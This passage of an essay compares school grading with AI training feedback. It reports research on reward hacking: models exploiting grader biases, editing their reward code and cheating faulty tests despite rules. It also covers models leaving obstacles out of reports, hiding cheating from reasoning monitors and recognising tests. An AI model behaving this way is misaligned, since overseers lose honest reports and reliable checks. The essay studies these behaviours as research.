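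Students also choose what to study, and those with mastery goals may lose marks by following their interests. In training, the developer chooses the prompts, so a model can't neglect a dull topic. It still has some choices within a task. A coding agent decides which files to open, how often to run the tests and what to mention in its report. Researchers can examine these choices for signs that the model is working out what the grader wants.

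### Models that researchers taught to exploit graders

The clearest case of a model using information about its graders to shape its answers is one that researchers trained to do so. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first trained a model on synthetic documents about the biases of reward models, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and left the rest out of that training. The model exploited the rest too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

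Separate habits can't easily account for that. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes gives a model no reason to cater to an unrelated grader preference that it has only read about. The result shows that a model can act on what it knows about its graders, as Cotra's argument requires.

The training was highly artificial, though. Marks and colleagues wanted a model with a hidden objective so that teams of investigators could practise uncovering it. They gave it documents detailing what reward models rate highly, then rewarded it for acting on them. Ordinary approval training includes neither step, although the web contains plenty of discussion of what raters prefer. The model may also have learned to do whatever the documents listed, which is simpler than learning to please its graders.

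In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained several models to imitate more than a thousand answers that exploited the way they would be graded, on harmless tasks such as writing a poem or a short function. Afterwards, the models also exploited the grading on new kinds of task. They tended to choose less knowledgeable graders, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that would give them a high score.

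A habit of tidy formatting would not produce a preference for ignorant graders. But the examples all taught the same lesson, so it isn't surprising that the models learned it as a general one. The models also learned by imitation, and no rater or mechanical check rewarded them during training. The experiment therefore shows how far gaming can spread once a model has learned it, but gives little evidence about whether approval training would teach it.

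*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment from Anthropic, addresses that question more directly. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattering a user's political views, and then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of trials. This is some evidence against a strong general desire for reward, but it isn't strong evidence about current models, which understand their own training much better.

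### When a check accepts a cheat

The largest recent experiment on how models respond to grading involved no training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told the agents not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could therefore pass the wrong test only by breaking the instructions.

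Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labeled by whether it had been accepted. In most cases the faulty test assigned the label automatically. No person approved the programs, so the experiments concern a mechanical check and bear only indirectly on approval.

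The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from separate experiments, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
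| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The jump from 7% to 44% is the strongest evidence for grader-reading, because nobody had shown these agents how to cheat. They had learned only how the check worked, and many then broke an explicit rule to satisfy it. Agents also copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled as accepted. They often cited this acceptance in their written reasoning, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behavior.

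Other results fit grader-reading less well. If the agents had cared only about acceptance, nearly all of them should have avoided a cheat that led to a penalty, but 68% still copied it. Vaid suggests that the record also showed agents how to pass the test. Every honest program failed the faulty test, while a teammate's cheat was working code that passed. Models readily copy solutions they see, so part of the effect may be a habit of imitation that has little to do with the grader.

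Some agents also seem to have been influenced by whether the test was valid. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra, though only from 95% to 81% for Luna. The cheat was still labeled as accepted, so an agent aiming only to pass would have had no reason to stop copying, unless it took the note as a sign that someone would look more closely.

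Vaid also tested whether agents would cheat on a new problem whose record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The underlying model was the same throughout, so the tendency to cheat apparently came mostly from the earlier conversation.

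In large networks of agents where the record showed programs without labels, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. If the agents had a lasting aim of beating the check, some should have kept cheating when the problem changed.

Labelling a cheat as accepted could also lead agents to disregard honest advice. When a teammate warned in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rule forbade the cheat, only 20% of agents copied the cheat if it was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

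Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it had evidently noticed the problem rather than failed to work out the cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

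Vaid expected models to respond to a group's acceptance partly because developers train them to produce work that people prefer. That may be right, but the experiments can't confirm it, because they used only finished models and never compared the same model with and without approval training. Developers also train these models heavily on programming tasks with verifiable rewards, which seems at least as likely as approval training to explain their tendency to make tests pass.

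### Reasoning about graders and leaving out bad news

Some models now reason in their written chain of thought about how they will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "verbalized metagaming". OpenAI examines it both in tests and during training.

Reward could strengthen thoughts like these, so they make Cotra's account more plausible than it would be for a model that never considered its graders. But they don't show what the model's motive is. A student who asks whether a topic will be on the exam may be fascinated by the subject but have only one evening left to revise.

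The absence of such thoughts would not be very reassuring either. Vaid describes earlier work in which researchers used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and added its verdict to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Cotra had predicted that a punished model might hide what it had done, but this can happen without the model wanting to hide anything. If training penalises cheating only when the reasoning mentions it, selection alone will make reasoning that doesn't mention it more common.

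OpenAI's latest models show a behaviour that looks more like working for a good mark. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An employer who isn't told about the missing file will think better of the work than it deserves. The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

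Each explanation is consistent with this. If raters tended to prefer reports that sounded finished, the models may have acquired a habit of writing them. A grader-reading model would leave out the obstacle because it predicted that mentioning it would lower the grade. Or the models may lack the skill to judge what a reader needs to know. The reward responsible may not have been approval, either. An automatic check that scored only the finished files would have given the models no incentive to disclose problems in the report.

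OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models could therefore mention the obstacles when asked, so a simple lack of ability is a less likely explanation. The result doesn't show whether the omissions came from habit or from the models working out what a grader wants. An instruction can override a habit, but a model that tries to work out what its grader wants can also use the instruction to infer what this reader wants. Changing the instructions during training might have different effects.

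The most direct way to tell whether models seek approval or only have habits that raters rewarded would be to see whether they leave out more when they think nobody will check, but this is becoming difficult. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that alignment tests are likely to become more misleading over time, so a new model with the same score as the old one may be worse.

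The scores alone can't establish that conclusion, since a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But a researcher who wants to study how a model works unobserved needs it to believe that no one is watching. If GPT-6.2 Astra can often tell when it is being tested, good behaviour in a test may show only how it acts when it expects to be graded.

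## Would written comments teach a model better than scores?

Written comments would probably teach a model better than scores if they identify what is wrong with an answer and the model can act on them. Pupils tend to learn more from comments than from grades, but much of their gain seems to come from motivation, which may have no counterpart in a model. The main reason to comment on a model's work is that a sentence can carry much more information than a score.

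### Comments, grades and praise in the classroom

Ruth Butler, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the best-known experiments. In *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler and Nisan (1986) gave 261 sixth-grade pupils two tasks in each of three sessions. Pupils made words from a set of letters and did a creative task, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. After the first two sessions, some pupils received a one-sentence comment, such as "You wrote many short words, but not many long ones". Others received a grade based on their standing in the class, and the rest got their booklets back without a comment or grade.

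In the last session, when pupils expected no feedback, those who had received comments or grades did about equally well on the word task (55.5 and 52.6 points), compared with 29.5 for pupils who had received neither. On the creative task, the comments group scored 32.6, while the grades group scored 17.1, only slightly more than the 15.1 of pupils who had received neither.

Butler added praise in *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation* (1987), an experiment in which 200 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils received individual comments, grades, standard praise or no feedback. Comments led to the highest later interest and performance, while praise had much the same effect as grades. Butler called both grades and praise "ego-involving", meaning that they turned pupils' attention to how able they were, as a performance goal does. Approval training is also more like praise than comments,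 since a rater who prefers an answer doesn't have to give a reason.

Many teachers write a comment and a grade on the same piece of work. Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this practice by randomly assigning twelve classes to receive comments, grades or both. The analysis covered 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes. The table compares the first session, before any feedback, with the last, when pupils again expected no feedback.

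| Feedback | Pupils | Interest (1–7) | Word task | Creative task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | High achievers | 6.00 → 6.61 | 18.77 → 24.27 | 19.36 → 24.95 |
| Comments | Low achievers | 6.05 → 6.45 | 10.14 → 13.50 | 10.27 → 14.27 |
| Grades | High achievers | 6.35 → 4.47 | 19.64 → 16.45 | 19.68 → 14.91 |
| Grades | Low achievers | 6.27 → 4.39 | 9.86 → 8.59 | 10.32 → 8.50 |
| Both | High achievers | 6.42 → 4.95 | 19.60 → 11.82 | 18.68 → 14.95 |
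| Both | Low achievers | 6.27 → 4.85 | 9.64 → 5.82 | 10.12 → 9.18 |

Adding a grade removed the benefit of the comment. Pupils who received both did no better than pupils who received only a grade, and significantly worse on the word task. When asked to recall their feedback on the creative task, only 45% of them remembered any of the comment, compared with 95% of pupils who had received comments alone.

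Butler assigned whole classes to conditions but analysed pupils as if they had been assigned individually, which makes the results look more certain than they are. With only four classes per condition, a few unusual classes could have affected the outcome. The experiment lasted three days, so it can't show what a year of comments would do.

Other research has found benefits from combining grades with comments. In a 1958 experiment by Ellis Page, described in the education magazine Kappan, students who received comments with their grades did better than students who received grades alone. This conflicts with Butler's finding that comments add nothing to a grade. Ohio State University reports a study in which students who received grades with written comments on a high-stakes test were more motivated than students who received no feedback. That result doesn't contradict Butler's finding that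 pupils did best with comments alone.

### Disputes over Butler's results

Thomas Guskey, an education researcher, argues that people who cite Butler in favour of abolishing grades have often not read the study. In *Grades Versus Comments* (2019), he points out that the grades depended on class rank, so a grade for meeting a clear standard might have a different effect. The results also don't cover the middle half of each class, or much younger or older students. These limits are good reasons not to generalise from Butler to all grading.

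Guskey also writes that grades reduced interest only among low achievers, which was true in the second session, when pupils expected another grade. By the last session, interest had fallen just as far among high achievers. Even in the second session, high achievers who expected grades did much worse on the creative task than those who expected comments (16.09 against 25.59). On the word task, their total matched the comments group's, but with more short words and fewer long ones.

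Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's cognitive evaluation theory holds that feedback harms motivation when people feel controlled by it and helps when it makes them feel competent without taking away their sense of choice. In *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation* (1989), they responded to the 1987 experiment by arguing that Butler had misrepresented this theory, overlooked relevant studies and drawn conclusions that the data did not necessarily support. Butler answered in *On the Psychological Meaning of Information About Competence* (1989) that their emphasis on autonomy limited what they could explain about achievement goals, and suggested combining the two theories.

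The 1988 data give Butler some support. High achievers stayed fairly interested while they could earn another good grade and lost interest when they couldn't. If Ryan and Deci were right that grades do harm by making pupils feel controlled, interest should have fallen among high and low achievers alike as soon as they expected a grade. But Butler did not measure how controlled the pupils felt, so the data can't rule out that explanation.

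### Rewards and praise more broadly

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) summarise their 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments. Many of these measured whether people chose to continue an interesting task after the rewards stopped. Tangible rewards for doing well, such as money or prizes, lowered this free-choice motivation by 0.28 standard deviations compared with no reward, while positive feedback raised it by 0.33.

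Effects varied widely around those averages. In most of the experiments on rewards for doing well, everyone received the full reward. In the six comparisons where some people received less, as happens with school marks, the harm was much greater (d = −0.88). Positive feedback helped college students (0.43) but had no significant effect on children (0.11), which makes Butler's result for praise less surprising. In five studies, informative praise raised motivation (0.66), while praise that put pressure on people lowered it (−0.44).

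Judy Cameron and David Pierce dispute that rewards do so much harm. They concluded from an earlier meta-analysis that the damage was limited and easy to prevent. With a co-author, they continued the dispute in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, calling the idea a myth in the subtitle. Both sides agree that praise can increase motivation.

The effect of praise may also depend on what is praised. Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, told fifth graders that they had done very well on a set of puzzles. They then told some that they must be smart, others that they must have worked hard, and a control group nothing more. After a second, much harder set, the children solved a third set and wrote about it to an unknown child in another state, reporting their scores. Of the children praised for intelligence,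 38% overstated their scores, compared with 13% of those praised for effort and 14% of the control group.

With about 30 children per group, this means 11 children in one group and 4 in each of the other two. Education Week (2017) describes a later study that found a similar pattern in cheating. In that study, 300 Chinese preschoolers played a guessing game. When the researcher left the room, 60% of the children who had been told "You're so smart" peeked at the answer, compared with 41% of those praised for doing well that time and 40% of those given no praise.

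The effects on performance have held up less well. Mueller and Dweck found that children praised for effort improved after the hard puzzles, while those praised for intelligence did slightly worse than before. *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (Li and Bates, 2019) reports a series of close replications with 624 Chinese children. Praise for intelligence had no significant effect on cognitive performance, and praise for effort helped only occasionally, and only on easier problems.

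### Information and motivation

A comment can help a pupil by giving information about what to change and by making the pupil more willing to work on the task. In most classrooms these effects occur together, but Butler's experiments partly separate them.

Butler's comments contained very little information. Before each session, all pupils heard the criteria for success, such as the number and length of words, and the comments did not go beyond these. A pupil might read that it was possible to think of more long words, which was already clear from the instructions. But the comment did tell the pupil which criterion they had met less well, and pupils acted on this. More than 90% of those advised to find more long words did so in the last session, compared with 27% of those advised to find more short ones.

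The pupils who also received a grade had the same information but made little use of it. Only 35% of those advised to find more long words did so, and only 25% of those advised to find more short ones. If the information alone had produced the benefit, these pupils should have done at least as well as the comments group. The grade must have changed how much attention they paid to the comment, or how much they cared. Butler also thought motivation determined whether pupils used the advice, but wanted further research on how much each factor contributed.

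Only the first of these explanations plainly applies to models, since training changes a model whether or not it is interested, so Butler's results are weak evidence that comments would help a model. Comparing how much a model can learn from each kind of feedback gives better evidence.

### How a model learns from a score

Suppose a model answers the question about antibiotics and a cold with 200 tokens, beginning with sound advice about rest and ending with the mistaken timetable. The reward model gives the whole answer a single score, r. The developer subtracts a baseline, b, often the average score of several answers to the same prompt. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm then changes the model's parameters, θ, in proportion to

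$$(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{200}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is everything the model has written before that token. The gradient, ∇, is the change in the parameters that would most increase the token's log probability. If the answer scores 0.3 and the average is 0.5, the multiplier is −0.2 for all 200 tokens, so training makes the good advice less likely along with the bad.

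A score can teach the right lesson, but it may take a great many answers. The advice about rest will appear in answers with high and low scores, so the changes to it will roughly cancel out, while the timetable will appear mostly in answers with low scores, at least if the scores reflect correctness. Some developers speed up the learning by grading separate steps of the model's reasoning.

A model sometimes learns nothing from its scores. If it writes eight programs and all fail a test, each program's score equals the average, so the multiplier is zero and the model doesn't change. Even a useful score contains little information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and a mark from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3. A written comment such as "Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so remove the timetable" shows the model where its mistake is, why it's a mistake and how to fix it.

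### How a model learns from a comment

The update above needs a number, so a developer has to turn the comment into something else. One way is to use it to produce a better answer. Scheurer, Campos, Korbak and colleagues (2023) describe this method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a person writes a comment on the answer.
2. A model receives the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revisions.
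3. The developer selects the revision that best follows the comment.
4. The developer trains the original model to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

In the last step, training raises the probability of each token in the revision. The comment is no longer in the input, so the model has to learn to give the improved answer on the first attempt. In the antibiotics example, it would learn from an answer that keeps the advice about rest and explains why antibiotics won't help.

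Another way is to turn the comment into a separate signal for every token. Hübotter, Lübeck, Behric and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The model goes over its original answer again, this time with the feedback in front of it, and its new predictions serve as a teacher for the model without the feedback. For each token, the difference between the two is

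$$d_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where c is the feedback. Suppose the first token of the timetable had a probability of 0.30 without the comment and 0.03 with it. Then d is ln(0.03 / 0.30), or about −2.3, and training makes that token much less likely. If the word "rest" goes from 0.20 to 0.22, d is about +0.1 and training hardly changes it. After a single answer, the model has a signal that separates the good advice from the bad.

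Both methods depend on the model understanding the comment. If a model can't follow the point about viruses, it will write a poor revision, and the comment will barely change its predictions for the timetable. A score doesn't have this limitation, because the training algorithm applies it without the model having to interpret it.

### Experiments that compare the two

In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on scores alone stopped improving and kept failing the same problems. When given written critiques, the models could solve some of those problems. The researchers then trained models on both their first answers and revisions guided by critiques, while still using scores. Average accuracy across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning was about 4 or 5 percentage points higher than with the other training methods they tried.

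Hübotter and colleagues also reported that their method achieved higher accuracy with fewer attempts than reinforcement learning from scores in scientific reasoning, tool use and programming. In programming, the feedback included automatically generated error messages. But the method also did better on tasks that returned only a score, because it used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a signal for every token, with or without written comments.

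In *GEPA*, a method developed by Agrawal, Tan, Soylu and colleagues (2025), a language model reads records of its attempts at a task, describes what went wrong and rewrites the instructions for the next attempt. This outperformed reinforcement learning from scores by up to 20% and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. However, the model's parameters don't change. What it learns is stored in the prompt, so it doesn't carry over to a task with a different prompt.

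These are good results for written feedback, but all three experiments mostly used tasks whose answers researchers could check. The experiments don't show that comments would stop a model from learning to please. A user who likes the antibiotics timetable might write, "Great, now add the weekend." A rater might complain that an honest answer sounds unsure, and the revision would sound confident whether or not it was right. Because comments contain more information than scores, they could also teach a rater's mistaken preferences faster.

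### Comments with and without a score

Butler's third condition suggests a simple test for models: give the same comments with and without a score. Before training any model, a researcher could start by showing one its own faulty answer with a comment, a comment and a score, a score alone, or only a request to try again, and measuring how often the revision fixes the fault named in the comment. If adding a score of 9 out of 10 led the model to ignore the comment, this would look like Butler's result. But the model might have sensibly inferred from the score that the fault was minor, so the researcher should assign some scores at random and tell the model so.

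The training version would use copies of one model, with the same prompts and the same number of answers. One copy would learn from revisions based on comments, one from scores, and one from both. The scores should come from a reliable check of correctness, at least in the first run. If they came from raters who preferred wrong answers, the copy trained on both might do worse only because the scores were misleading. A fourth copy could learn from comments written about other answers. If comments help because of the information they carry, these mismatched comments should be nearly useless.

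The evidence so far suggests that adding scores to written comments would help. In an experiment on writing summaries, Scheurer and colleagues got better results from comments and comparisons together than from either alone. A reward model trained on the comparisons picked the best of the finished summaries, so the scores had little chance to interfere with what the summarizing model learned from the comments. *Critique-GRPO* found that training on both scores and critiques worked better than training on scores alone, but that comparison doesn't show whether critiques would do better alone.

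## Would changing what is graded favour understanding?

Changing what is graded can favour understanding, to the extent that the grader can tell understanding from imitation. Models make fewer hidden errors when developers reward sound reasoning as well as right answers. A shopping chatbot gives more honest advice when it learns from ratings customers gave after finding out what they had bought. But every change also gives the learner something new to imitate, just as some students learned from Marton and Säljö's questions to produce summaries without understanding the text.

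### Are verifiable rewards mastery training or a stricter exam?

A developer who distrusts raters can instead reward the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. The model can't increase this verifiable reward through flattery. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a proof.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on such a reward. They looked at solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning and sorted 131 faults into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Sometimes the model inferred a general rule from a few cases, or used an invalid method that happened to give the right answer, as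 when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In 21 cases the model took what the researchers call a miracle step, writing the correct answer after confused working that didn't lead to it.

The researchers suspected that the model had memorised some of these answers, so they asked it for final answers with no working and looked at its 64 most likely replies. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. If the model had memorised the answers, it was using a surface strategy that the reward could not discourage.

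Larger models also reached right answers by unsound reasoning in 2025. Mang and colleagues tested some of them on 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly by unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, since the researchers chose questions likely to elicit unsound reasoning. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much wider gap between right answers and sound solutions. Grok 3 mini got the right answer on 71.5% of the paper's problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions were still acceptable when the steps were graded too.

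More recent evidence is more favourable to answer-only rewards. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model that learned to solve logic problems from a reward for the final answer alone. In 1,768 solutions with correct answers, 94.6% of the steps followed logically, and in 89.4% of the solutions the earlier steps supported the final answer. Solutions had about 50 steps, so each still contained nearly three unsound steps on average. A model trained directly on correct proofs scored higher on both measures, at 98.2% and 97.7%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that rewarding correct answers promotes correct reasoning.

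Both sets of results fit the principle that training reinforces whatever tends to earn reward. A model rarely reaches the right answer to a long logic problem without sound steps, so rewarding correct answers also rewards sound steps. Sound steps matter much less for getting the right answer to a competition problem when the model has partly memorized that answer.

Verifiable rewards are closer to a stricter exam than to mastery training. As with a mastery goal, the task sets the standard, whatever an audience thinks. But a student can take a strict exam with any goal, and preparing for it builds understanding only if understanding is the easiest reliable way to pass.

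Making the exam even stricter requires information that the check doesn't have. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that if a check accepts some wrong answers, its feedback alone can't reduce them without also losing correct ones. The paper proposes adding audits, which establish whether accepted answers are really correct. Its method uses them to push the model away from accepted wrong answers, but only in directions that leave the overall chance of acceptance unchanged. This is the chance of a correct answer plus the chance of an accepted wrong one, so for small adjustments, correct answers must gain whatever wrong ones lose. The push also has to be strong enough to overcome the ordinary training, which can keep moving the model towards errors. A teacher might do something similar by asking a few students with full marks to explain their answers.

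### Marking the working

Many teachers give marks for students' working as well as for their answers. Process supervision is the counterpart in machine learning, and gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. The mark for a step shows where an error is but, unlike a written critique, does not explain it.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on the steps that lead to them, using school mathematics problems. A model trained on final answers got 16.6% of problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 14.8% wrong. The gap was larger in the reasoning, where people found a faulty step in 12.4% of the first model's solutions with right answers and 4.4% of the second's. The figure was 3.8% for a model trained on marks for each step.

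These error rates are uncertain because the people who checked the steps often disagreed. If a fault counted only when both checkers saw it, the 12.4% would fall to 2.1%, and if one checker was enough, it would rise to 22.8%. The two approaches were also less distinct than expected, because a reward model trained only on final answers matched people's marks for the steps more closely than it matched the answers it was trained on. Using that model as the reward in training cut faulty working to 5.5%.

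Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a reward model on 800,000 labels for individual solution steps. When they used it to pick the best of many attempts at each of 500 problems, 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right answer. It picked correct solutions more often than a reward model trained on final answers, including on recent science and mathematics exams (72.9% against 63.8%). But they didn't use this grading of steps to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment leaves open whether such training would improve that model.

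Labelling steps by hand is expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a cheaper method, Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step. The step's mark is the share of completions that reach the right answer, so it gets 0.75 if six of eight do. This may bring back the original weakness, since a model that remembers the answer can reach it even from a bad step.

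Proofs need a different approach because they often have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark proofs as complete (1), sound with minor errors (0.5) or fatally flawed (0). They then trained a verifier model to list each proof's faults and predict its mark. At first the reward depended only on the predicted mark, so the verifier could earn full reward with unsound reasoning, by inventing a fault in a flawed proof and still giving it the right low mark.

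Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real. When they added its judgments to the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second model also assigned these scores, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write reports that model scores highly.

The model that wrote the proofs had to assess its own work too. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward was

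$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark the model gave itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. (The reward was zero if the format was wrong.) The table shows the most a model could earn in each case.

| Proof | Model's own verdict | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
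| Minor errors | Complete | 0.50 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, and a higher one still for fixing it. With a great deal of computation, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the model hadn't merely learned to write proofs that its own verifier would accept. We can't tell from the scores how much of the success came from the grading used in training and how much from the computation.

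Mang and colleagues more directly compared rewarding answers with rewarding working. They trained a model by rewarding it for how well its whole solution met criteria written for each problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71% compared with rewarding only the answer. On a 2024 competition, the share of problems for which the model found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

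Models can still game marks for working, because the marker is usually another language model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained small models using only marks for steps. The models earned rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, by padding their working for one marker and writing almost nothing for another. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI marker was sometimes too generous to proofs with a polished structure and technical vocabulary, although overall it was too harsh about as often as it was too generous. AI markers in *QEDBENCH* (2026) could identify a fatal error and still give generous partial credit.

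Unsound working that looks convincing would be less likely to earn reward if it were checked mechanically. *VeriLogic* (2026) bases part of the reward on whether the proof submitted with each line of reasoning passes a check. The check doesn't cover every step the model writes in ordinary language, so some unsound working could still go undetected.

### Penalising confident errors

Most exams give a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models state falsehoods confidently partly for the same reason. The researchers examined ten popular tests of models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and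 developers tune their models to do well on them.

Their proposal is to tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive when c(1 − t) is greater than (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence is above t. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

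| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues give the cost at 0.75 as 2, but a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.

Schools and universities have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues mention Indian entrance exams such as the JEE, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT. With five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. Certainty-based marking also asks students to state how sure they are. Suppose they choose one of three certainty levels, which earn 1, 2 or 3 points for a right answer and lose 0, 2 or 6 respectively for a wrong one. The middle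 level gives the best average score when a student is between 67% and 80% confident, and the highest level does above 80%.

These exams show that penalising wrong answers is practical, but not that it improves students' understanding. The penalty rewards students for judging accurately what they know. A student who has memorised the textbook can be confident and correct without understanding it, and a cautious student may skip questions they would probably have answered correctly.

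For models, Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument and a survey of tests, but they did not train a model on the new rule. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues suggests how much abstaining could help. Their best system got 12.7% of final answers wrong when it had to answer every question and 2.7% when it could decline 30% of them.

A model could respond to a harsh penalty by declining nearly everything, which guarantees a score of zero. It could also give vaguer answers, such as a season when the question asks for a date. A test with several thresholds would expose a model that always declines, because at a threshold of 0 it should answer every question.

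Unreliable graders are a more serious problem. The penalty applies only when the grader notices the error, so the score depends on the chance that the grader will accept the answer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted about 65% of wrong answers from one of the trained reading models. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers at that rate and always accepts right ones. If the model is only 30% likely to be right, its chance of acceptance is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65, or about 76%. That is above a threshold of 75%, so answering would raise the model's expected score. The rule would teach the model to bluff when the grader is likely to miss the error, so confidence penalties work best when the correct answers are known.

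### Rating after the consequences appear

A test some weeks after a lesson can show whether students have kept what they learned, but delaying the test doesn't always change which group does better. In Marton and Säljö's experiment with questions between sections, the same group did better on both immediate and delayed tests.

For advice from a chatbot, the equivalent is to rate it once the results are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the researchers who studied lying in a simulated shop, tested this as a remedy. A simulated customer asked an assistant about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the assistant only after learning whether the purchase had the feature they needed. A larger language model played the customer and simulated the outcome. The study compared this method with ordinary training on ratings given straight after the conversation.

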